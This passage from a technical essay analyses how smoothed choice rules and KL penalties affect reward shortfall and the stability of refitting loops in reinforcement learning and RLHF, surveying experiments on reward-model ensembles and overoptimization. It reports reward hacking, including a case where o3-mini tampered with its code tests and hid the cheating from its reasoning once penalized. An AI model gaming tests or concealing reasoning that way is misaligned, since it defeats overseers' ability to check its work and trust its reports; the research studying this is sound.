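This expression is largest at g = 1/(4L), where it equals 1/(16L). Every rule with a choice slope of at most L therefore loses at least 1/(16L) at some gap. For example, at L = 1, a gap of 0.25 can raise the probability of the better action from 0.5 to at most 0.75. The agent then takes the worse action at least a quarter of the time and loses at least 0.0625 on average.

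A rule attains this minimum if its probability rises linearly from 1/2 at the tie until it reaches 1. With two actions, the Tsallis penalty gives exactly this rule. The table compares it with the three other smooth rules.

| Choice rule | Largest shortfall | Gap where it occurs | Setting that gives L = 1 | Largest shortfall at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Tsallis penalty) | 0.125τ | 0.50τ | τ = 0.50 | 0.063 |
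| Posterior sampling, normal belief | 0.17s | 0.75s | s = 0.40 | 0.068 |
| Softmax | 0.28τ | 1.28τ | τ = 0.25 | 0.070 |
| Worst case over an ℓ2 ball | 0.16ρ | 0.58ρ | ρ = 1 | 0.160 |

The performance loss from posterior sampling and softmax is within 12% of the minimum. The ℓ2 rule loses about two and a half times the minimum because its response is steepest just before the agent becomes certain. To keep that part of the curve within the steepness limit, the designer has to make the response near the tie much flatter than the limit requires.

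The shortfall is largest at intermediate gaps. It is zero when both actions are equally good, and it shrinks again when one is clearly better. At L = 1, a softmax agent loses only 0.008 at a gap of 1.25, and the straight-line rule has no shortfall once the gap reaches 0.5.

The loop also affects which gaps occur. Softmax drivers who settle at an even split between the side road and the main road have no shortfall, because both roads are worth 1/2. Exact maximizers all get 0 in one round and 1/2 in the next, so they average 1/4. If the main road were worth 0.6, softmax drivers with τ = 0.3 would settle with about 55% on the main road and the side road worth 0.545. They would average 0.575, 0.025 less than a driver who always took the main road, while exact maximizers would average 0.3.

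### Higher stakes and more actions

The convergence guarantee requires kLd to be below γ/β, where k is the change in the reward gap per unit of change in the proxy and d is the distance between the data that the two actions produce. Together with the minimum shortfall, this means that an agent whose slope meets the condition gives up more than

kdβ/(16γ)

at some gap, provided that gaps of that size occur.

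If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, k and this minimum also become ten times as large. In the side road example, softmax drivers needed a temperature of about 0.25, and their largest shortfall was 0.07. With ten times the rewards, they need a temperature of about 2.5, and their largest shortfall is 0.70, which is the same share of the rewards at stake. Berthet and colleagues prove that, for perturbed maximizers in general, multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves the average choice unchanged. If the designer instead left the temperature at 0.25, the drivers' shortfall would never exceed 0.07, but the sensitivity would rise to 10 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

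Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, prove that no smooth (Lipschitz) rule can always secure a fixed share of the best available reward, whatever the stakes. Suppose that one action is worth v and the other nothing. To secure 90% of v, the agent must take the better action at least 90% of the time, however small v is. If the two actions swap values, the probabilities must swap as well. As v shrinks, the rewards before and after the swap become almost identical, but the probabilities must still change sharply, which the Lipschitz condition rules out. Rules that respond only to the ratios between rewards do not help either, because their shortfall grows without limit as the stakes rise.

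Softmax's performance shortfall also rises with the number of actions. With n actions it is at most τ ln n, a bound that Epasto and colleagues take from earlier work on privacy. The worst case is when one action is better than n − 1 others that are tied. The largest shortfall is then 0.28τ for two actions and 4.4τ for a thousand, compared with bounds of 0.69τ and 6.9τ.

Whether another rule can improve on softmax depends on how one measures a change in the rewards. Epasto and colleagues prove that if every reward may change by up to r at once, any rule's slope must be at least of the order of ln n divided by its largest shortfall. Softmax is within a constant factor of that bound. If one instead measures the change by its Euclidean length, a piecewise linear rule does better. It never takes an action that trails the best by more than a chosen limit, and its slope is at most a fixed multiple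 of one over that limit, however many actions there are. Softmax cannot offer this guarantee, because it gives every action some probability. Even to keep its average shortfall within the same limit, it needs a slope that grows with ln n. With two actions, the piecewise linear rule is the straight-line rule in the table. With more, it differs from the Tsallis rule, whose slope can grow with the square root of n.

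Berthet and colleagues prove that when a perturbed maximizer chooses among routes, rankings or other structured options, the shortfall is at most a constant times the amount of noise. Halving the noise halves this bound but doubles their bound on the slope.

### By whose standard the agent loses

All these shortfalls are calculated as if the agent's estimated rewards were correct, which a worst-case optimizer does not assume. In the earlier example, with estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a disc of radius 0.2, taking the first action with probability 0.69 instead of 1 raises the agent's worst-case reward by 0.018. If the estimates are exactly right, the agent earns 0.569 on average, which is 0.031 less than it would earn by always taking the first action.

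Similarly, Brekelmans and colleagues show that an agent with a KL penalty earns at least its penalized value under every reward in its set. With the same two estimates, τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the agent earns 0.573 if the estimates are right and at least 0.562 under every reward in the set. An agent that always took the first action would earn 0.6 if the estimates were right, but could earn as little as 0.531 under other rewards in the set.

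Hedging can also increase reward if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the true rewards are 0.45 and 0.60, which lie within the disc around the estimates of 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that takes the first action with probability 0.69 earns 0.497, while one that always takes it earns 0.45. The gain of 0.047 is more than the hedging agent would lose if the estimates were right.

Even so, hedging may not raise average reward. Suppose the original estimates are right with probability q, and the true rewards are otherwise 0.45 and 0.60. Hedging then has a higher expected reward than always taking the first action only if q is below 0.6. In that case the second action has a higher expected reward than the first, so an agent that considered both possibilities would choose the second. Judged by expected reward, hedging helps when the central estimate is not the agent's true best guess or is badly wrong,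 for example because the agent trusts a proxy that leaves out lava. This was the case in the experiments by Husain and colleagues, where a moderate entropy penalty helped agents trained on altered rewards.

Posterior sampling lowers an agent's expected reward unless the agent learns something useful from it. Suppose action A always yields 0.5, and action B always yields either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal probability. B has the lower mean, 0.45, so an agent that considers only the next reward always takes A. A posterior sampler takes B with probability 1/2 and learns its value the first time it does so. This trial loses 0.05 on average but has an even chance of adding 0.1 to the reward from every later choice. Over 100 choices, the sampler gains about 4.85 more than an agent that always takes A. An agent that planned ahead would try B immediately and gain 4.9, so it would not need to randomize.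 Once the sampler knows what B yields, sampling has no further benefit and it stops randomizing.

The agent that gives up reward may also not be the one that benefits from convergence. A bank might want its weights to settle, but an individual applicant has no reason to accept a worse chance of a loan to help that happen. The drivers, by contrast, all benefit when the traffic settles.

### When the loop settles on a poor outcome

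Even if smooth behavior makes the loop converge, the stable point may be a bad one. The coin example showed a small difference between the stable proxy and the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case where the stable proxy is the worst of all. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and deploying θ makes the outcome z equal to εθ. If β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, the convergence condition holds and each refit multiplies the proxy by 0.75, so the proxy approaches 0. The average loss at 0 is 0, while any other proxy has a loss of −0.25θ² on the data it produces. If proxies range from −10 to 10, refitting ends at a loss of 0, although a proxy at either end of the range would have a loss of −25. Widening the range increases this difference without limit.

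Miller and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out for an owner who optimizes directly for the data each proxy will produce. If ε is below γ/(2β), half the convergence threshold, the loss of a proxy on its own data is strongly convex, so it has one minimum that standard methods can find. The result also assumes that any fixed proxy's average loss is never higher on the data produced by deploying a blend of two proxies than on a blend of the data the two produce.

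Heavier regularization can satisfy this condition without improving the outcome. Adding θ²/2 to the loss in the example raises γ to 2, and the penalized loss on a proxy's own data becomes 0.25θ². The stable point at 0 is now the best proxy under the penalized loss but still the worst under the original loss.

A penalty can also move the stable point. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a learner takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εᵣp for A and 1/2 + εᵣp for B, so taking A more often increases the reward for B. Always taking B is stable because both rewards are then 1/2, and the learner gains nothing by switching. But taking A a quarter of the time gives a higher average reward of 1/2 + εᵣ/8, which is 0.525 if εᵣ is 0.2.

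Adding their quadratic penalty to a single-decision version of this example makes refitting replace p with 1/2 − 0.2p/λ, which converges only if λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the stable policy is the best one, p = 1/4, but refitting alternates around it unless it starts there. At λ = 0.4, refitting converges quickly to p = 1/3 and earns 0.522. At λ = 2, it earns 0.508, because the penalty pushes the policy close to an even split. The general theorem of Mandal and colleagues would require λ above 4.8, where the learner earns 0.504 and keeps only 15% of the possible gain over always taking B. In this example, a penalty slightly above the minimum therefore loses little reward, while one large enough for the general guarantee gives up most of the possible gain.

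In the coin example, any penalty of this kind makes the result worse. Without a penalty, the stable proxy is 0.25 and the best proxy is 1/3. Adding θ² to the loss moves the stable proxy to 0.11, further from the best one, and raises its average loss from 0.188 to 0.213.

This damage is limited when the data react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal proxies lie within 2Mε/γ of each other, where M is the largest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A penalty reduces this distance by raising γ, but the optimum is then that of the penalized loss. For losses that are convex but have no minimum curvature, they show that a suitable penalty makes refitting converge to a proxy whose original loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a multiple of √ε/(1 − ε). When ε is small, reducing it a hundredfold lowers this bound only about tenfold. Mandal and colleagues prove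 a similar result for policies, with a bound proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the larger of the two sensitivities.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* searches directly for the best policy instead of refitting. The learner tries many slightly altered versions of its policy, measures how well each performs in the environment it produces, and shifts the policy in the direction that improves performance. In the simulation where refitting never left the uniform policy, this method found better ones. It needed about 800,000 policy evaluations, which would be impractical if each one required a real deployment.

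The paper proves that this search finds the policy that scores best on the penalized objective if the entropy penalty is large enough relative to the environment's reaction. For the simulated environment, the formula would require a temperature of at least 20,000, but the experiment used 0.5. Since rewards there are at most 1 per step, a penalty that large would make the uniform policy practically optimal. The stable and optimal policies would then agree, but only because reward would have almost no effect on which policy is best.

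## Experiments with trained policies and language models

Trained models are neither exact maximizers nor ideal softmax agents, so only experiments can show how sharply their behavior changes when the reward changes. The direct test is to train the same model on two slightly different rewards and compare the resulting policies. Xu ran a test of this kind, but most other experiments with uncertain or robust rewards measured how well the final policy performed rather than how much it changed with the reward.

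### Two slightly different safety rewards

Xu started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Xu then used reinforcement learning to train it on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. Models 1 and 2 were trained on the same data in the same proportions, but Xu slightly modified the safety reward model for Model 2. The two models' scores differed substantially on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks. Model 3 had the same reward models as Model 1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its scores also differed considerably from Model 1's.

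The comparison of Models 1 and 2 measures sensitivity to a changed reward, but it cannot show a discontinuity. Xu does not quantify the reward change, so we cannot calculate the ratio of the response to that change, and a steep but continuous response could produce the same two results. Xu acknowledges that random sampling during training makes results vary from run to run but mentions no repeat runs with different random seeds, so some of the difference between the models could be noise.

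Training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The ideal policy under this penalty follows a softmax rule with τ = 0.001, so its choice slope is 250. Large shifts are therefore possible even where the theory guarantees a Lipschitz response. This is only a rough guide because training also normalized rewards within each group of eight responses, which can magnify small differences in reward.

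Xu interprets several experiments by other researchers as signs of the same instability. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code, and its rate of attempts reached nearly 80%. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model kept cheating but hid it. In another, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below a requested length. Missing the target by 100 tokens lowered the reward by only 0.03, yet the models learned to control their length. These cases show that an added reward term can redirect behavior, but Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in the cheating experiment is unknown and that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

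### Best-of-n selection with different reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, come closer to showing how sensitivity grows with optimization strength. They studied reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with three billion parameters, agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

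They then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose different responses from the same n candidates.

| n | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining |
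|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% | 33% | 25% |
| 16 | 60% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| 32 | 68% | 50% | 66% | 53% |

At n = 64, disagreement on summaries reaches 74% for models with different pretraining. The difference between two given reward models does not depend on n, so by this measure the ratio of behavior change to reward change is about 3.4 times as high at n = 64 as at n = 2.

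Disagreement is only an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two best-of-n policies, because they could choose different responses from each set of candidates and still have the same overall distribution of responses. Also, two models that disagree on a fifth of all pairs differ by more than a slight perturbation, so the table provides little evidence about very small changes.

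Best-of-n selection can itself change abruptly when scores change slightly, depending on the candidate responses. Suppose a model can produce only responses A and B, each with probability 1/2. At n = 4, selection returns A with probability 15/16 if A has the higher score and 1/16 if B does, so when the scores are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in them can shift this probability by 7/8. If there are many possible responses with well-spread scores, a small change reorders only a few closely scored pairs, and the policy changes gradually.

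Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the reward models agree less on how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Strong optimization can thus increase both how much two reward models differ on those responses and how strongly the policy reacts to the difference.

### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

A common way to represent uncertainty about the reward is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining them in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model with seven billion parameters, called the gold model, stood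 in for human judgment. In some runs they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the preferences.

The experiments measured overoptimization, in which the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

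If designers use an ensemble so that they can weaken the KL penalty, the policy may exploit errors less but react more steeply when the reward changes. By the softmax formula, a KL coefficient of 0.2 limits the choice slope to 1.25, while a coefficient of 0.01 allows a slope of up to 25.

The rules also differ in how the combined score depends on the individual scores. Suppose four reward models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it 5. The table includes a soft minimum, −β ln(average of exp(−score/β)), with β = 1.

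| Rule | Combined score | Change if the fifth score rises to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | +0.02 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1 | −0.06 |
| Soft minimum | 0.22 | +0.0002 |

The mean, the minimum and the soft minimum never change by more than the largest change in any member's score. The minimum has a corner where a different member becomes the lowest, but it doesn't jump. The variance-penalized score has no such limit, because its slope grows as the members' scores move apart. It can also fall below every member's score, as it does here.

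*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the soft minimum by letting an adversary change the distribution of scores, subject to a KL penalty with coefficient β. The soft minimum approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A Bayesian derivation gives the same correction with the opposite sign, so Bayesian reasoning alone does not make an agent cautious. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no training experiments.

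Hahami and colleagues by default use the same β for the policy's own KL penalty. The choice slope is then 1/(4β) with respect to the mean score and 1/(8β²) with respect to the variance. At β = 0.1, the slopes are 2.5 and 12.5, and at β = 0.01 they are 25 and 1,250. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. Under strong optimization, refitting the ensemble could therefore change the policy mainly because the variance estimate is noisy. Hahami and colleagues also allow separate coefficients. In best-of-n selection, the variance weight that worked best for Coste and colleagues was 0.5, far below the 50 that the default gives at β = 0.01.

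None of these rules makes the choice of response smooth, because an exact maximizer of the combined score still switches abruptly between responses when their scores tie. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score and returns the response with the highest result. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives its penalty from a rounded set of reward errors, but it applies the worst case to each response separately, so the rounding does not smooth the choice. In language model training, any guaranteed smoothness usually comes from the KL penalty.

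Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits from caution than Coste and colleagues did. For the largest models, best-of-64 summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. With ensembles of five differently pretrained reward models, the win rate rose to 90.0% using the mean of their scores, 89.5% using the mean minus one standard deviation, and 88.3% using the minimum.

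They also found reward hacks that no ensemble prevented. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were formatted as lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were, because the ensemble's members all favored lists. The spread of such an ensemble would be a poor substitute for the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The members can agree closely, and all be wrong, on responses far from their training data. An agent that sampled one of them would then behave almost like an exact maximizer.

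### Turning near-ties into ties

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, but a popular reward model scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, a higher score than Farah's. A softmax policy with τ = 1 that started with Djokovic and Farah equally likely would end up preferring Djokovic by about 66 million to one.

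One method estimates the reward model's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. It then groups responses with similar scores and gives every response in a group the same reward. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, policies trained this way were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. In a controlled test with a misleading reward for style, grouping also kept the policy from getting worse at its main task. These experiments measured performance and reward hacking, not sensitivity.

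Grouping can both increase and reduce smoothness. Small changes to scores within a group no longer affect the reward, but a small change near the edge of a group can move a response to a different reward. Grouping also creates exact ties, which a KL penalty handles smoothly because tied responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a Bayesian reward model with hidden factors. It reports less overoptimization and better robustness to new kinds of data, both of which are measures of quality.

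### Robustness of a fixed policy

Eysenbach and Levine trained policies for a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then tested their robustness by adding an obstacle that was absent during training. A policy from standard reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A policy trained with an entropy term had learned many routes and often got around it. They stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had earlier used a computational experiment to support the link between entropy and robustness to changed rewards.

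The puck experiment measured how well a fixed policy performs after the environment changes. It did not measure sensitivity, which is how much a policy changes after retraining. A policy that ignored its reward would have zero sensitivity, but it might hit every obstacle.

### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the full refitting loop on small language models, with eight random seeds for almost every design. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model chose between pairs of answers, and a new reward model learned from these choices. The policy then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the KL coefficient was 0.0001.

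In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In later rounds, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but most designs improved little after the third round. The best design trained the reward model on all preference data collected so far and restarted the policy from the original model each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because the policy could not recover from early overoptimization.

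Training on all past data also limits how much each round can change the reward model, since by the fourth round only a quarter of the data are new. But the better scores seem to come more from the larger data set than from this damping. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds while keeping the amount of data constant, the results were only slightly better than with the latest data alone. With the smaller reward models, averaging the models from all rounds was not significantly better than using only the newest. With the larger ones, both averaging and taking the minimum improved substantially and came close to the best design by the fourth round.

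Wolf and colleagues recorded gold scores, the policy's KL divergence from its starting model, and the difference between the proxy's and the gold model's score distributions. They did not report how far the policy moved from one round to the next. Scores that level off do not show that the loop has converged, because the policy could keep switching between equally good behaviors. They also kept the KL coefficient fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have reduced the policy's movement between rounds.

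They discuss the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues and conclude that its sensitivity condition generally fails, because a small change in reward can greatly change the optimal policy. The ideal policy under their KL penalty does have a finite choice slope, but at 2,500 it is too large to be of much use. The strong convexity condition is also a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the usual loss for preference data. The loss is therefore flat in that direction unless the designer adds a penalty, as Eisenstein and colleagues did.

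### How to measure sensitivity directly

None of these experiments measures the ratio of behavior change to reward change as the reward change becomes small. To measure it, a researcher could fit one reward model to a set of preferences and others to versions with, say, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of the labels changed. The size of each reward change would be the average change in the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, since adding a constant to all of those responses' scores does not affect the choice between them. The researcher would then train the same starting policy against each reward model, at several KL coefficients and with several random seeds.

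Language models assign a probability to every response, so the total variation distance between two policies can be estimated from sampled responses. For long responses, small differences at each token can add up to a large distance, so the comparison should also include how often each policy shows specific behaviors, such as refusing a request or answering with a list. Comparing runs that share a reward model but have different seeds would show how much of the distance is noise. But averaging over seeds could hide a jump, as averaging over independent drivers did. If individual runs fall into two distinct groups, and a small reward change alters only the share of runs in each group, the next refit will still receive data from one group or the other.

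If behavior is a Lipschitz function of reward, halving a small reward change should roughly halve the behavior change, so the ratio of behavior change to reward change levels off. At a jump, the behavior change stays the same and the ratio doubles. Distinguishing the two requires small enough reward changes. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the probability of one of two responses rises from 10% to 90% as its reward relative to the other increases by 4.4β. At β = 0.01, any reward change much larger than 0.044 could make a smooth change in behavior look like a jump.

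Repeating this experiment at lower KL coefficients (β) would test the claim about uncertain optimizers. For a single reward model, the theory predicts that the largest ratio grows in proportion to 1/β. The same should be true for the mean or minimum of an ensemble, while the variance penalty could be worse. If the policy instead samples a reward model from a broad belief for each response, the ratio should reach a limit set by the width of that belief. Five reward models would be too few for this test, because the sampling policy's behavior could still jump by a fifth whenever one model changed its ranking.

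The experiment is feasible with small models. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 processor for four rounds with one seed, or about 9 hours per round. Testing five reward models, four KL coefficients and five seeds would require 100 single-round runs, or roughly 900 hours. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours to generate and score their best-of-n responses.

A researcher could test convergence by starting two refitting loops from slightly different reward models and measuring the distance between the loops after each round. If the distance fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and then to 0.036, each round would multiply it by 0.6, which is the contraction the theorem requires. Pairs of loops with identical rewards but different seeds would show the distance below which noise hides any further contraction.
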